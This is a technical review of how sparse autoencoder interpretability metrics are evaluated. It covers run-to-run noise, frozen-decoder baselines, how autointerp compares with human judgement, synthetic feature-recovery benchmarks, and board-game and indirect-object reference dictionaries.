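Repeating an evaluation on the same SAE changes the score, because a new seed selects different texts, latents or starting weights for the probe. Chanin ran each metric five times on a Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents and calculated the standard deviation s of the five scores. If a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five runs, s is itself uncertain, so the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 from the t-distribution instead of the usual 1.96:

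smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

| Metric | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes (k = 1) | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
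| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP (N = 50) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' abstract, the probing and autointerp comparisons each have a gap of 0.03. For probing with one latent, that is below the threshold of 0.035, so a single run of each SAE could not establish either that the trained one was better or that the two were equal. The threshold depends on the SAE. On the 16,000-latent dictionary, s for the same metric was only 0.004, which gives a threshold of about 0.016, and a gap of 0.03 would exceed it.

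The autointerp gap of 0.03 is nearly twice the threshold of 0.016, but that threshold is for 1,000 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues scored 200. Averaging over a fifth as many latents should make the noise √5 times larger, raising s to about 0.009 and the threshold to about 0.035. Chanin's runs with 200 latents had a standard deviation of 0.010, close to this estimate of s. Korznikov and colleagues also used different test passages, so the adjusted threshold is a rough guide. The autointerp gap could be real or noise.

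Evaluating each SAE three times lowers the threshold to 2.27 s by Chanin's formula (the paper's text says 1.6 s, which doesn't match the formula), or 0.020 for probing with one latent. But repeated evaluation only reduces measurement noise. Two SAEs of the same design, trained from different seeds, can differ in their true scores, and a claim about the design has to allow for that. The RAVEL score varied by only 0.001 when Chanin evaluated the same SAE again, while Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.049 over three seeds for the trained BatchTopK SAE at layer 12. Most of that variation must come from retraining or from differences between the two test setups.

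RAVEL's small noise also hides a trade-off between its two components, cause and isolation. Each varied by almost 0.02 between runs, but their average hardly changed. In some runs the fitted mask apparently changed more of what it should change and also more of what it should leave alone. Anyone who reported only the cause score would see differences between SAEs that came from run-to-run variation in the fitted mask.

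### Scores during training

An SAE usually gets better with training, at least at reconstruction, so a good metric should rise as training continues. Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activations without the rest. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement all rose during training, but SCR and TPP scores fell when the evaluator deleted many latents.

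During training, TPP rose in all four SAEs when ten or fewer latents were deleted and fell in all four when 50 or more were deleted. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the usual setting of ten deleted latents. In the one with 50 active latents, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens after the warm-up. That is about three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR, so the decline is unlikely to be measurement noise. Someone who chose a checkpoint by SCR would prefer an SAE from early in training.

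This test assumes that training improves the features, which the frozen baselines call into question. SCR could be falling because the SAE gets worse in some respect, but two results count against this explanation. Whether TPP rises or falls depends on how many latents are deleted, even though the SAE is the same in each case. SCR was also unreliable in Chanin's synthetic experiments, where the features are known. A rising score needs similar caution, because it can rise with reconstruction quality even if the features don't improve.

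Chanin also tested how well each metric distinguishes SAEs. For each metric, he divided the spread between the four deliberately different SAEs by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next within a single training run. The ratio was 14.2 for squared reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for autointerp.

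Close variants were much harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each, and split the variance of every score into parts due to the version, the training seed and the checkpoint. The version accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores, a share that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic measures such as explained variance, two came from sae-probes, and the last was RAVEL disentanglement. For ordinary probing with one latent, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the version for 5%.

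The metrics also gave conflicting rankings of the close variants. Their rankings of the four very different SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka versions. These results matter most to people who tune SAE designs. A trained SAE and one with a completely frozen component differ far more than two Matryoshka variants do, so the metrics' trouble telling close variants apart can't by itself explain a tie between a trained SAE and a frozen baseline.

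### Which baseline tests which metric

A baseline is a useful null for a metric when the part of it that the metric depends on contains nothing learned. The table applies this criterion to Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma. Each pair of numbers gives the baseline's score, then the trained SAE's.

| Metric | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Suitable null |
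| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autointerp | Frozen part has no direct effect | Restricted part has no direct effect; 0.87 or 0.88 v 0.90 | Fair test; trained SAE leads | Frozen encoder |
| Probing (k = 1) | Frozen part has no direct effect; 0.692 v 0.721 | Restricted part has no direct effect; 0.659 v 0.721 | Fair test; 0.638 v 0.721 | Frozen encoder |
| RAVEL editing | Fair test; 0.554 v 0.720 | Tie not due to the metric's design; 0.728 v 0.720 | Fair test; 0.641 v 0.720 | Fully random SAE, and an edit that does nothing |
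| Explained variance | Fair test; 0.430 v 0.852 (uniform) | Clear gap; 0.785 v 0.852 | Fair test; 0.475 v 0.852 | Uniform frozen decoder |

For probing and autointerp, the fair comparison is with the frozen encoder, and the trained SAE scores higher. Two designs, two kinds of random encoder and three model layers give twelve comparisons on probing with one latent. The trained SAE scored higher in all twelve, by 0.052 to 0.178, and the difference was significant in eleven. With five latents, it again scored higher in all twelve, by 0.076 to 0.167. At layer 12, the gap between the trained BatchTopK SAE and the uniform frozen encoder was 0.118 with five latents, close to the 0.114 between Chanin's original and random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues stress that frozen baselines score well above the 0.50 expected from random guessing, but a random encoder does too.

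The frozen decoder differs slightly from Chanin's shuffled one. Shuffling leaves the encoder unchanged, so probing results must be the same apart from noise. Freezing the decoder changes how the encoder trains, because it must learn to select from random directions. A near-tie on probing therefore shows that an encoder can learn to detect concepts well without a learned decoder.

With the uniform frozen encoder's score as the floor, the covariance-matched frozen decoder covered 65% of the range with one latent ((0.692 − 0.638) / (0.721 − 0.638)) and 56% with five. On the raw scale, the figures are 96% and 94%. Noise in all three scores makes these percentages imprecise, but "nearly the same score" clearly overstates the similarity.

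The soft-frozen decoder did worse, covering 25% of the range with one latent. With five latents it scored 0.723, slightly below the random encoder's 0.731, even though its own encoder had trained freely. At the other two layers it covered between 13% and 66% of the five-latent range, depending on the design. The soft-frozen SAE may score low because it spreads each concept over so many latents that no five are enough.

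On RAVEL, the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one, even though the metric does respond to a wrong decoder. The trained SAE had not reached the top of the scale either, since the supervised reference from Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.87. Two explanations from the previous section remain. The soft-frozen directions may have learned a good deal within their limits, and RAVEL's mask may gather a concept from a group of latents. Chanin's damaged dictionaries test only whether a metric detects severe damage, so they can't show how much each explanation contributed.

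### Autointerp against human judgement

A floor shows what the lowest scores mean, but not that higher scores correspond to latents that people find easier to understand. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* with an odd-one-out task. The grader sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted. In four of them, a latent fires on the highlighted tokens. The fifth is an intruder with random highlights. To pick the intruder, the grader needs some idea of what the other four have in common but doesn't have to put it into words. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

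They took 56 latents from SAEs on SmolLM2, a small open language model, and did the task themselves. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the passages where the latents fired most strongly. It was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. The table gives the correlation between each automated score and the human accuracy for the same latents.

| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy |
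| --- | --- |
| Language model on the same task | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of passages according to a small embedding model | 0.48 |

SAEBench's autointerp uses detection. Detection's correlation of 0.50 with human accuracy means that it accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and with 56 latents the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.67. Fuzzing may agree better with human accuracy partly because it highlights tokens, as the human task does. Paulo and Belrose knew the subject well and designed the task, so other graders might do worse or disagree more. On a smaller set of latents, though, the scores of their two human graders correlated at 0.87.

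Even perfect agreement with human judgement would not show that a metric detects features the network learned, because people can confirm only that a latent is easy to understand. For example, anyone could find the intruder for a random network's "vegetables" latent, because the other four passages all contain the word.

Fuzzing agrees better with people than detection does, but it is less reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A good score should not depend much on wording, but when they only paraphrased the descriptions, the correlation for fuzzing was 0.24 on Pythia-160M and 0.27 on a larger model, Apertus-8B, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. Detection was also unreliable when they drew a new random set of passages, with correlations of only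 0.18 and 0.07.

These low values are consistent with Chanin's finding that the autointerp score of a whole SAE is stable to within about 0.004, because errors in individual latents' scores average out over 1,000 latents. The average can therefore be used to compare a trained SAE with a baseline, provided both are scored with the same pipeline. A list of an SAE's ten most interpretable latents, however, may change completely with a new sample. Comparing scores between papers is riskier, since Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of text, sample, describing model and wording together changed scores more than the design of the SAE did.

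Some test items can also be answered without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. In passages where a latent fires, the pipeline marks only the tokens with fairly strong activation. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation, rounded up. The non-firing passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks and this fixed number had a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on firing and non-firing passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges, which had the description.

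The judges do not seem to have relied on the counts. When Chen removed the cue, a Llama judge's score changed by only 0.001. The latents in Heap and colleagues' control scored at chance on fuzzing, which also suggests that the judges did not use the counts. Published rankings may therefore be sound, and SAEBench's passages have no marks to count. But the level of a fuzzing score is weak evidence about a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's result next to every score. Shuffling the descriptions provides another baseline. One commercial scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 given the right descriptions and 0.013 given shuffled ones.

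An average over randomly sampled latents also mostly describes latents that fire rarely, and those that fire often hardly affect it. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) weight latents by dominance, the share of an input's total activation that comes from one latent. In the median SAE of the hundreds they studied, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated one another. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 has only about a one-in-seven chance of including even one of the ten that fire most often.

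It is less clear whether autointerp also gives higher scores to latents that respond to single tokens. The best evidence is indirect. Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model had a higher median score because it had many single-token latents. A direct test would compare single-token and context-dependent latents that human graders find equally clear. If the single-token latents still scored higher, the metric would be biased towards the kind of latent that random networks also produce.

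A latent can also score well while missing most of the cases its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new text with the same properties as the passages on which a latent fires, and checked whether it fired again. Many interpretable latents often failed to fire, even though human raters confirmed that the new text was similar. Autointerp rarely detects this problem. Suppose a latent fires on half of all passages about tax law, and one passage in a thousand is about tax law. The ten random passages in SAEBench's test would include a missed case for only about one such latent in 200, so missed cases would almost never lower the score. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider, in all seven SAE designs they tested.

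## Synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data provide the ground truth that language models lack. The researcher chooses the feature directions, mixes them into artificial activation vectors and trains an SAE on the vectors alone. Comparing the SAE's dictionary with the chosen directions shows how well the SAE recovered the features. The researcher can also check whether a metric such as sparse probing gives higher scores to SAEs that recovered more of the features.

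### Activations and recovery scores

The artificial vectors are built to satisfy the superposition hypothesis. The researcher draws random directions g₁ to gₘ and forms each vector by adding them up with coefficients bᵢcᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. In the simplest version, each feature is active with a fixed probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The features have no meaning, but the researcher has a complete record of the samples on which each one was active, whereas labels on real text are never complete.

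There are several ways to score recovery. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each true feature's highest cosine with any of the SAE's decoder directions d, and averages over the features:

MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is also an average of cosines, despite its name. It first pairs features with latents one to one, choosing the pairs that maximize the total cosine, so a latent can count for only one feature. MMCS and MCC both depend only on the decoder.

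Firing F1 also depends on the encoder. It matches each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction and compares the samples on which the two are active. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The SAE's score is the average over its latents.

Suppose there are three features, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Features 2 and 3 are equally common and never occur together. An SAE has learned feature 1 twice, so latents 1 and 2 both have the direction (1, 0, 0) and fire whenever feature 1 is active. Latent 3 has the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6) and fires whenever feature 2 or 3 is active.

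| Score | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMCS | (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 | 0.80 |
| MCC | (1 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 | 0.60 |
| Firing F1 | (1 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 | 0.89 |

MCC is the lowest because one of the two copies has to pair with feature 3, which is perpendicular to it. MMCS counts latent 3 as a match for both of the features it blends. F1 is the highest because it doesn't penalize the duplication or the lack of a separate latent for feature 3. Only latent 3 has an imperfect F1, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

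Random latents can also score above zero on these metrics. If 3,200 latents point in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, a feature's best cosine with any of them is about 0.35, so an MMCS of 0.35 would be no better than random. Counting only features with a best cosine above 0.8 avoids this problem, because random latents almost never get that close.

### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

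Korznikov and colleagues ran such a test before their experiments on language models. Their synthetic data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each sample. They chose this ratio of 32 features per dimension to match the size of real SAEs; earlier synthetic studies had typically used about two. They trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. The SAEs therefore had the right size and sparsity for the data, which nobody can ensure with a language model.

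When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed number of active latents per sample, which limits the alternative solutions that training can find.

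They then made some features much more common than others, as in real SAEs, with the most common active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

Explaining 71% of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features may sound contradictory, but a short calculation that is not in the paper shows why it isn't. A feature contributes variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. The paper spreads the logarithms of the frequencies evenly from 10^(−5.5) to 10^(−1.2), a range of 4.3 powers of ten. The most common fraction q of the features then carries a share of the variance of about

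1 − 10^(−4.3q)

This is 50% for q = 0.07 and 59% for q = 0.09. An SAE that learned only those features would have most of what it needs to explain 71% of the variance, and rough approximations could supply the rest. Learning a feature that is active on 3 samples in a million reduces the training loss very little.

This calculation doesn't apply to the first experiment, where all features were equally common and the floor matters more. For 3,200 latents, 100 dimensions and an L0 of 20, the earlier estimate for selecting from fixed random directions puts the floor at an explained variance of about 0.61. A perfect SAE could score 1, since these data contain no noise. The three failing designs scored 0.67, which should have been a warning because it is only about 15% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. The trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma scored 0.85, about 74% of the way from its floor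 of 0.43 to a perfect score.

The failing SAEs are the best evidence so far that training can end in a nearly arbitrary dictionary. They also fit the lazy-training hypothesis much better than the SAEs on Gemma do. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes similar training, in which the reconstruction error of SAEs with a sparsity penalty fell sharply within a few thousand updates. The penalty then turned the SAEs' directions towards the true features, but too slowly to reach them. A theory of the two-feature case had predicted a different error, in which one latent merges a general feature with a more specific one. The trained SAEs, which had many features to learn, did not merge features this way, so a proof about the best possible dictionary may not describe the one that training reaches.

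### The encoder as a bottleneck

The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features. If these were the most common ones, they carried almost 99% of the variance, yet the SAE explained only about 71%. In that case, either many of the recovered directions were only roughly right, or the encoder often activated the wrong latents.

Even an encoder that used exactly the right directions would often mistake inactive features for active ones, because 3,200 features share only 100 dimensions. Suppose 20 features are active, each with a strength of 1. The dot product of an active feature's direction with x is then about 1, while that of an inactive feature varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √20/√100, or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will therefore exceed 1 by chance.

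Classical dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE uses a fixed encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared the two on data with 100 features in 47 dimensions, 10 of them active at a time. With more training samples, the MCC of a classical method rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98, but more data did not close the gap for SAEs. The features were therefore recoverable from the data, and the paper attributes the gap to the SAEs' encoder. The encoder can't be the whole explanation in general, because Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE had an ordinary encoder and still recovered nearly every feature when all were equally common.

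### A larger and more structured benchmark

Features in a real network presumably depend on one another. A network that represents "golden retriever" probably represents "dog" at the same time. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a benchmark with such dependencies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each sample. Most of the features (10,880) form 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The benchmark also includes weak random correlations between features.

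The data are also less crowded than Korznikov and colleagues'. By the same rough calculation as before, an inactive feature would look as strong as a typical active one on only about one sample in sixty. A more realistic setting than Korznikov and colleagues' could be easier if it has more dimensions per active feature, though they argue that it could only be harder because they left out correlations.

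Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka did best, with a firing F1 of about 0.88. For comparison, they trained a supervised linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes averaged 0.974. The features could therefore be detected linearly with labels, but the SAEs, which were trained without labels, did not fully recover them.

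Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best but reconstructed poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs did the opposite. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. They pick the latent whose direction best matches x, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left.

The toy dictionary from the first section, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how this can go wrong. Suppose x = (2, 4) consists of 2 of the first feature and 4 of the second. Matching Pursuit picks latent 3 first, at 4.4, because it has the largest dot product with x. That leaves a residual of (−0.64, 0.48), so it adds latent 2 at 0.48. This reduces the squared error from 0.64 to 0.41, but the strongest latent still represents a feature that is absent from x.

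Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern at scale. They reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more. Explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit and fell for the other designs, but Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 also fell. Anyone who used explained variance to choose among these designs would have picked one that recovers features poorly.

The ranking of designs is less settled than this suggests. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured MMCS. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.83, JumpReLU 0.50, BatchTopK 0.49 and Matryoshka 0.38. Matryoshka came last in their study but first in the other, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different training settings and measured recovery differently, and either difference could explain the reversal.

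Later work exceeded the F1 of 0.88. The LessWrong post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked on the benchmark largely unsupervised and raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder that corrects its first estimate over a few steps, adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. With more than three steps, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, which drops any active latent that doesn't help the reconstruction.

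These results suggest that the poor recovery came from particular designs and training methods, since other SAEs of the same size did much better on the same data. It is unclear whether the improvements help with language models. The post reports mixed results so far, including a version of the new encoder that seemed to break, and its author suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one benchmark.

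### Do the metrics track recovery?

Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test the metrics. He trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven L0 values each, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench metrics. In a probing task, the label might be whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is, as in the earlier example of the letter L. TPP used four children of the same parent as classes. SCR used pairs of features from different trees, with one as the target and the other as the spurious attribute.

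The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and each of the two recovery scores across the 35 SAEs. A correlation of 1 would mean the metric ranks the SAEs exactly as the recovery score does. With 35 independent SAEs, values between about −0.33 and 0.33 would be compatible with no relationship.

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing for single features, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
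| Probing for single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations\*, k = 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

\*Each combination includes both common features and rare ones that the SAE is too narrow to cover.

Probing did best, but its main weakness is that it saturates. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It is therefore easier to identify a bad SAE with probing than to tell two good ones apart.

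At its usual setting of ten deleted latents, TPP had no relationship with MCC. It tracked MCC better on a control task that used only features so rare that the SAEs were not expected to learn them. A valid metric should show no relationship with MCC on that task.

SCR looks acceptable at ten deleted latents, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built the perfect SAE with the true feature directions in its decoder and an encoder that returned each feature's exact strength. One possible reason for the low ranking is that a perfect SAE stores the spurious attribute in only one or two latents, so deleting ten also removes latents that the probe needs. When the evaluator deletes 500, SAEs that recover the true features better tend to score worse.

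L0 makes these correlations harder to interpret. F1 fell as L0 rose in four of the five designs, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. A metric that simply increases with L0 would therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does at 500 deleted latents. Comparing only SAEs with the same L0 would remove its influence.

The correlations also changed when Chanin altered the synthetic features. For SCR with ten latents deleted, the correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 when feature strengths varied widely to −0.10 when features were active more often. For probing for single features with k = 16, the correlation ranged from 0 to 1. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these values are very imprecise, but they give no reason to trust SCR.

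Probing tracks MCC even though probing depends only on the encoder and MCC only on the decoder. In an ordinary SAE the two train together, so a good encoder usually comes with a good decoder. Freezing or shuffling the decoder breaks that link. The correlation therefore supports using probing to compare ordinary SAEs, but provides little evidence about an SAE with a frozen decoder. It gives some weight to the trained SAEs' lead over frozen encoders on Gemma, because probing depends on the encoder, which was the random part.

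Autointerp and RAVEL can't be tested this way, because autointerp needs text that a judge can read and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change. The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on these two metrics, so synthetic data don't explain the most important ties.

### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are directions that add up. That is true in the benchmark but may not be in a real model, so an SAE that fails the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, since they can't be blamed on features that break the assumption. But the benchmark could be harder than a language model in other respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they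 overlap or how they depend on one another. The benchmark's settings also affect how SAEs rank. For example, when feature strengths varied widely, the oldest design, with a simple sparsity penalty, had the best MCC.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a similar caution about mathematical results on SAEs. A proof that an SAE fails in a specified model identifies a possible failure, but doesn't show that every trained dictionary has it.

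Recovery on SynthSAEBench is imperfect partly by design. The SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs for language models to always be too narrow too. Such an SAE reduces its error by mixing features that have no latent of their own into the latents it has. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, a decoder of this width reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when trained on the true feature activations. The original best MCC of 0.78 is therefore closer to what is achievable than it looks.

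TopK produced the most awkward result for synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained version on Gemma, as they did with BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. That may be right, but they base it on scores that, by their own argument, cannot establish whether features were recovered. TopK might have recovered more of Gemma's features without scoring higher on these metrics. A better test would be whether training with different random seeds produces the same features.

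Synthetic data could also help explain why the soft-frozen decoder scores well. Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Chanin trained one on data with known features. In SynthSAEBench's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 4,096 random starting directions has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given feature. If a latent started there and turned toward the feature as far as the restriction allows, its cosine would reach about 0.70, within the range of MCC values for ordinary trained SAEs. Soft-frozen latents that got close to 0.70 would have learned much of what ordinary latents learn. But if their cosines stayed near 0.13, their good scores on Gemma would be much stronger evidence against the metrics.

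## Trained networks whose contents are partly known

Synthetic vectors have known features but don't come from a network. For some trained networks, part of what they represent is known. For example, a model that predicts chess moves has to keep track of the board, and the board can be computed from the moves. These labels don't depend on any SAE, but each task suits only some of the metrics.

### Boards that a network never sees

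Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. Each transformer has eight layers and 512 numbers per activation vector. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model learned from 16 million human games. Although both models receive only a list of moves, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations.

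The researchers wrote down yes-or-no properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such properties (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and Othello has 128 (64 squares times two disc colours). They then scored SAEs in two ways.

Coverage measures how well a single latent can detect each property. The evaluator counts a latent as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. For each property, the evaluator finds the latent and fraction with the best F1 score, then averages these scores over all properties.

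In board reconstruction, several latents can indicate the same property. Using 1,000 games, the evaluator lists for each latent the properties that hold at least 95% of the time when that latent is on. On 1,000 new games, the evaluator predicts a property whenever at least one of its listed latents is on, then compares the predicted board with the real one, again using F1.

Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 for this property is 0.4. Together, the four latents identify every such position, so they get full credit on board reconstruction.

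The table shows the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For chess and Othello, a ground-truth score clearly separates trained networks from random ones. On a scale where the random network scores 0% and the probes score 100%, the trained SAEs score 87% on reconstruction for chess and 96% for Othello. On coverage, they score only 43% and 35%. The latents together therefore encode most of the board, but few properties have a dedicated latent.

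Othello coverage is also less impressive than it looks. By a rough count that is not in the paper, the board holds about 34 discs on average over a game, so about 27% of the 128 properties are true at a typical moment. An always-on latent would therefore get an F1 of about 0.4. Board reconstruction avoids this problem because such a latent would fail the 95% precision requirement.

Heap and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that such a gap would appear in language. Their random networks scored well on autointerp because many latents fired on a single token. A random chess network could have such latents too, for instance one for the move "Nf3", and Karvonen and colleagues say that many latents in their trained models also reflect surface properties such as the presence of a token. Neither score counts these latents. A latent for one token can't show whether a knight is still on f3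 twenty moves later, because that depends on the moves made since.

The gap therefore depends on which properties the researchers chose. Autointerp might still show no gap on the same chess SAEs, since a latent for one move is easy to describe. A language task could show a gap if its labels, such as which character in a story is holding the key, depended on many tokens. Labels like "nurse" are much easier to guess from single words.

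Board games can also test reconstruction metrics. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on loss recovered at a given L0, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction, a real difference that loss recovered did not reflect. A soft-frozen SAE would be worth testing here too.

A good score may not be due entirely to the SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the same study, reports that the Othello network's own neurons did quite well on coverage without any SAE. The Othello model is still in use, for instance in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which is about detecting rule violations.

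### A supervised dictionary for one kind of sentence

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a reference dictionary inside a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had already traced the attention heads involved in this task. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

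Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of them comes first. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed a vector from the activations a of a given head:

u(object = Mary) = E[a | object = Mary] − E[a]

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus one vector for each of the three attributes. Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average over sentences with Mary as the object is (3, 1), and the average with John as the object is (1, 4). The vectors for Mary and John are then (2, 0) and (0, 3). To change the object from Mary to John, the evaluator subtracts (2, 0) from the activation and adds (0, 3).

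Makelov and colleagues checked that this dictionary worked before using it as a reference. Their 2024 preprint reports that, in more than 80% of cases, such an edit led to the same next token as inserting the activation from a sentence that really had the other value. Another set of labels, which recorded the first, second and third names in the sentence, approximated the model's activations poorly, so a labelling that makes sense to people can still fail the check.

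They then compared SAEs with the reference on three tests, training some SAEs on the task's own sentences and others on general web text.

- For approximation, they replaced activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did well if they had trained on the task's sentences, but not if they had trained on general text.
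- For control, they removed or added at most two latents and checked whether the model's next token changed as it should. ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the reference. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.
- For interpretability, they compared when a latent fired with the attribute values, or with combinations of them. Many latents had an F1 above 0.8. The reference vectors get 1 by construction.

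An edit could pass the control test by overwriting everything. For example, an SAE with one latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and order could make any edit by swapping a single latent, without having separated the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

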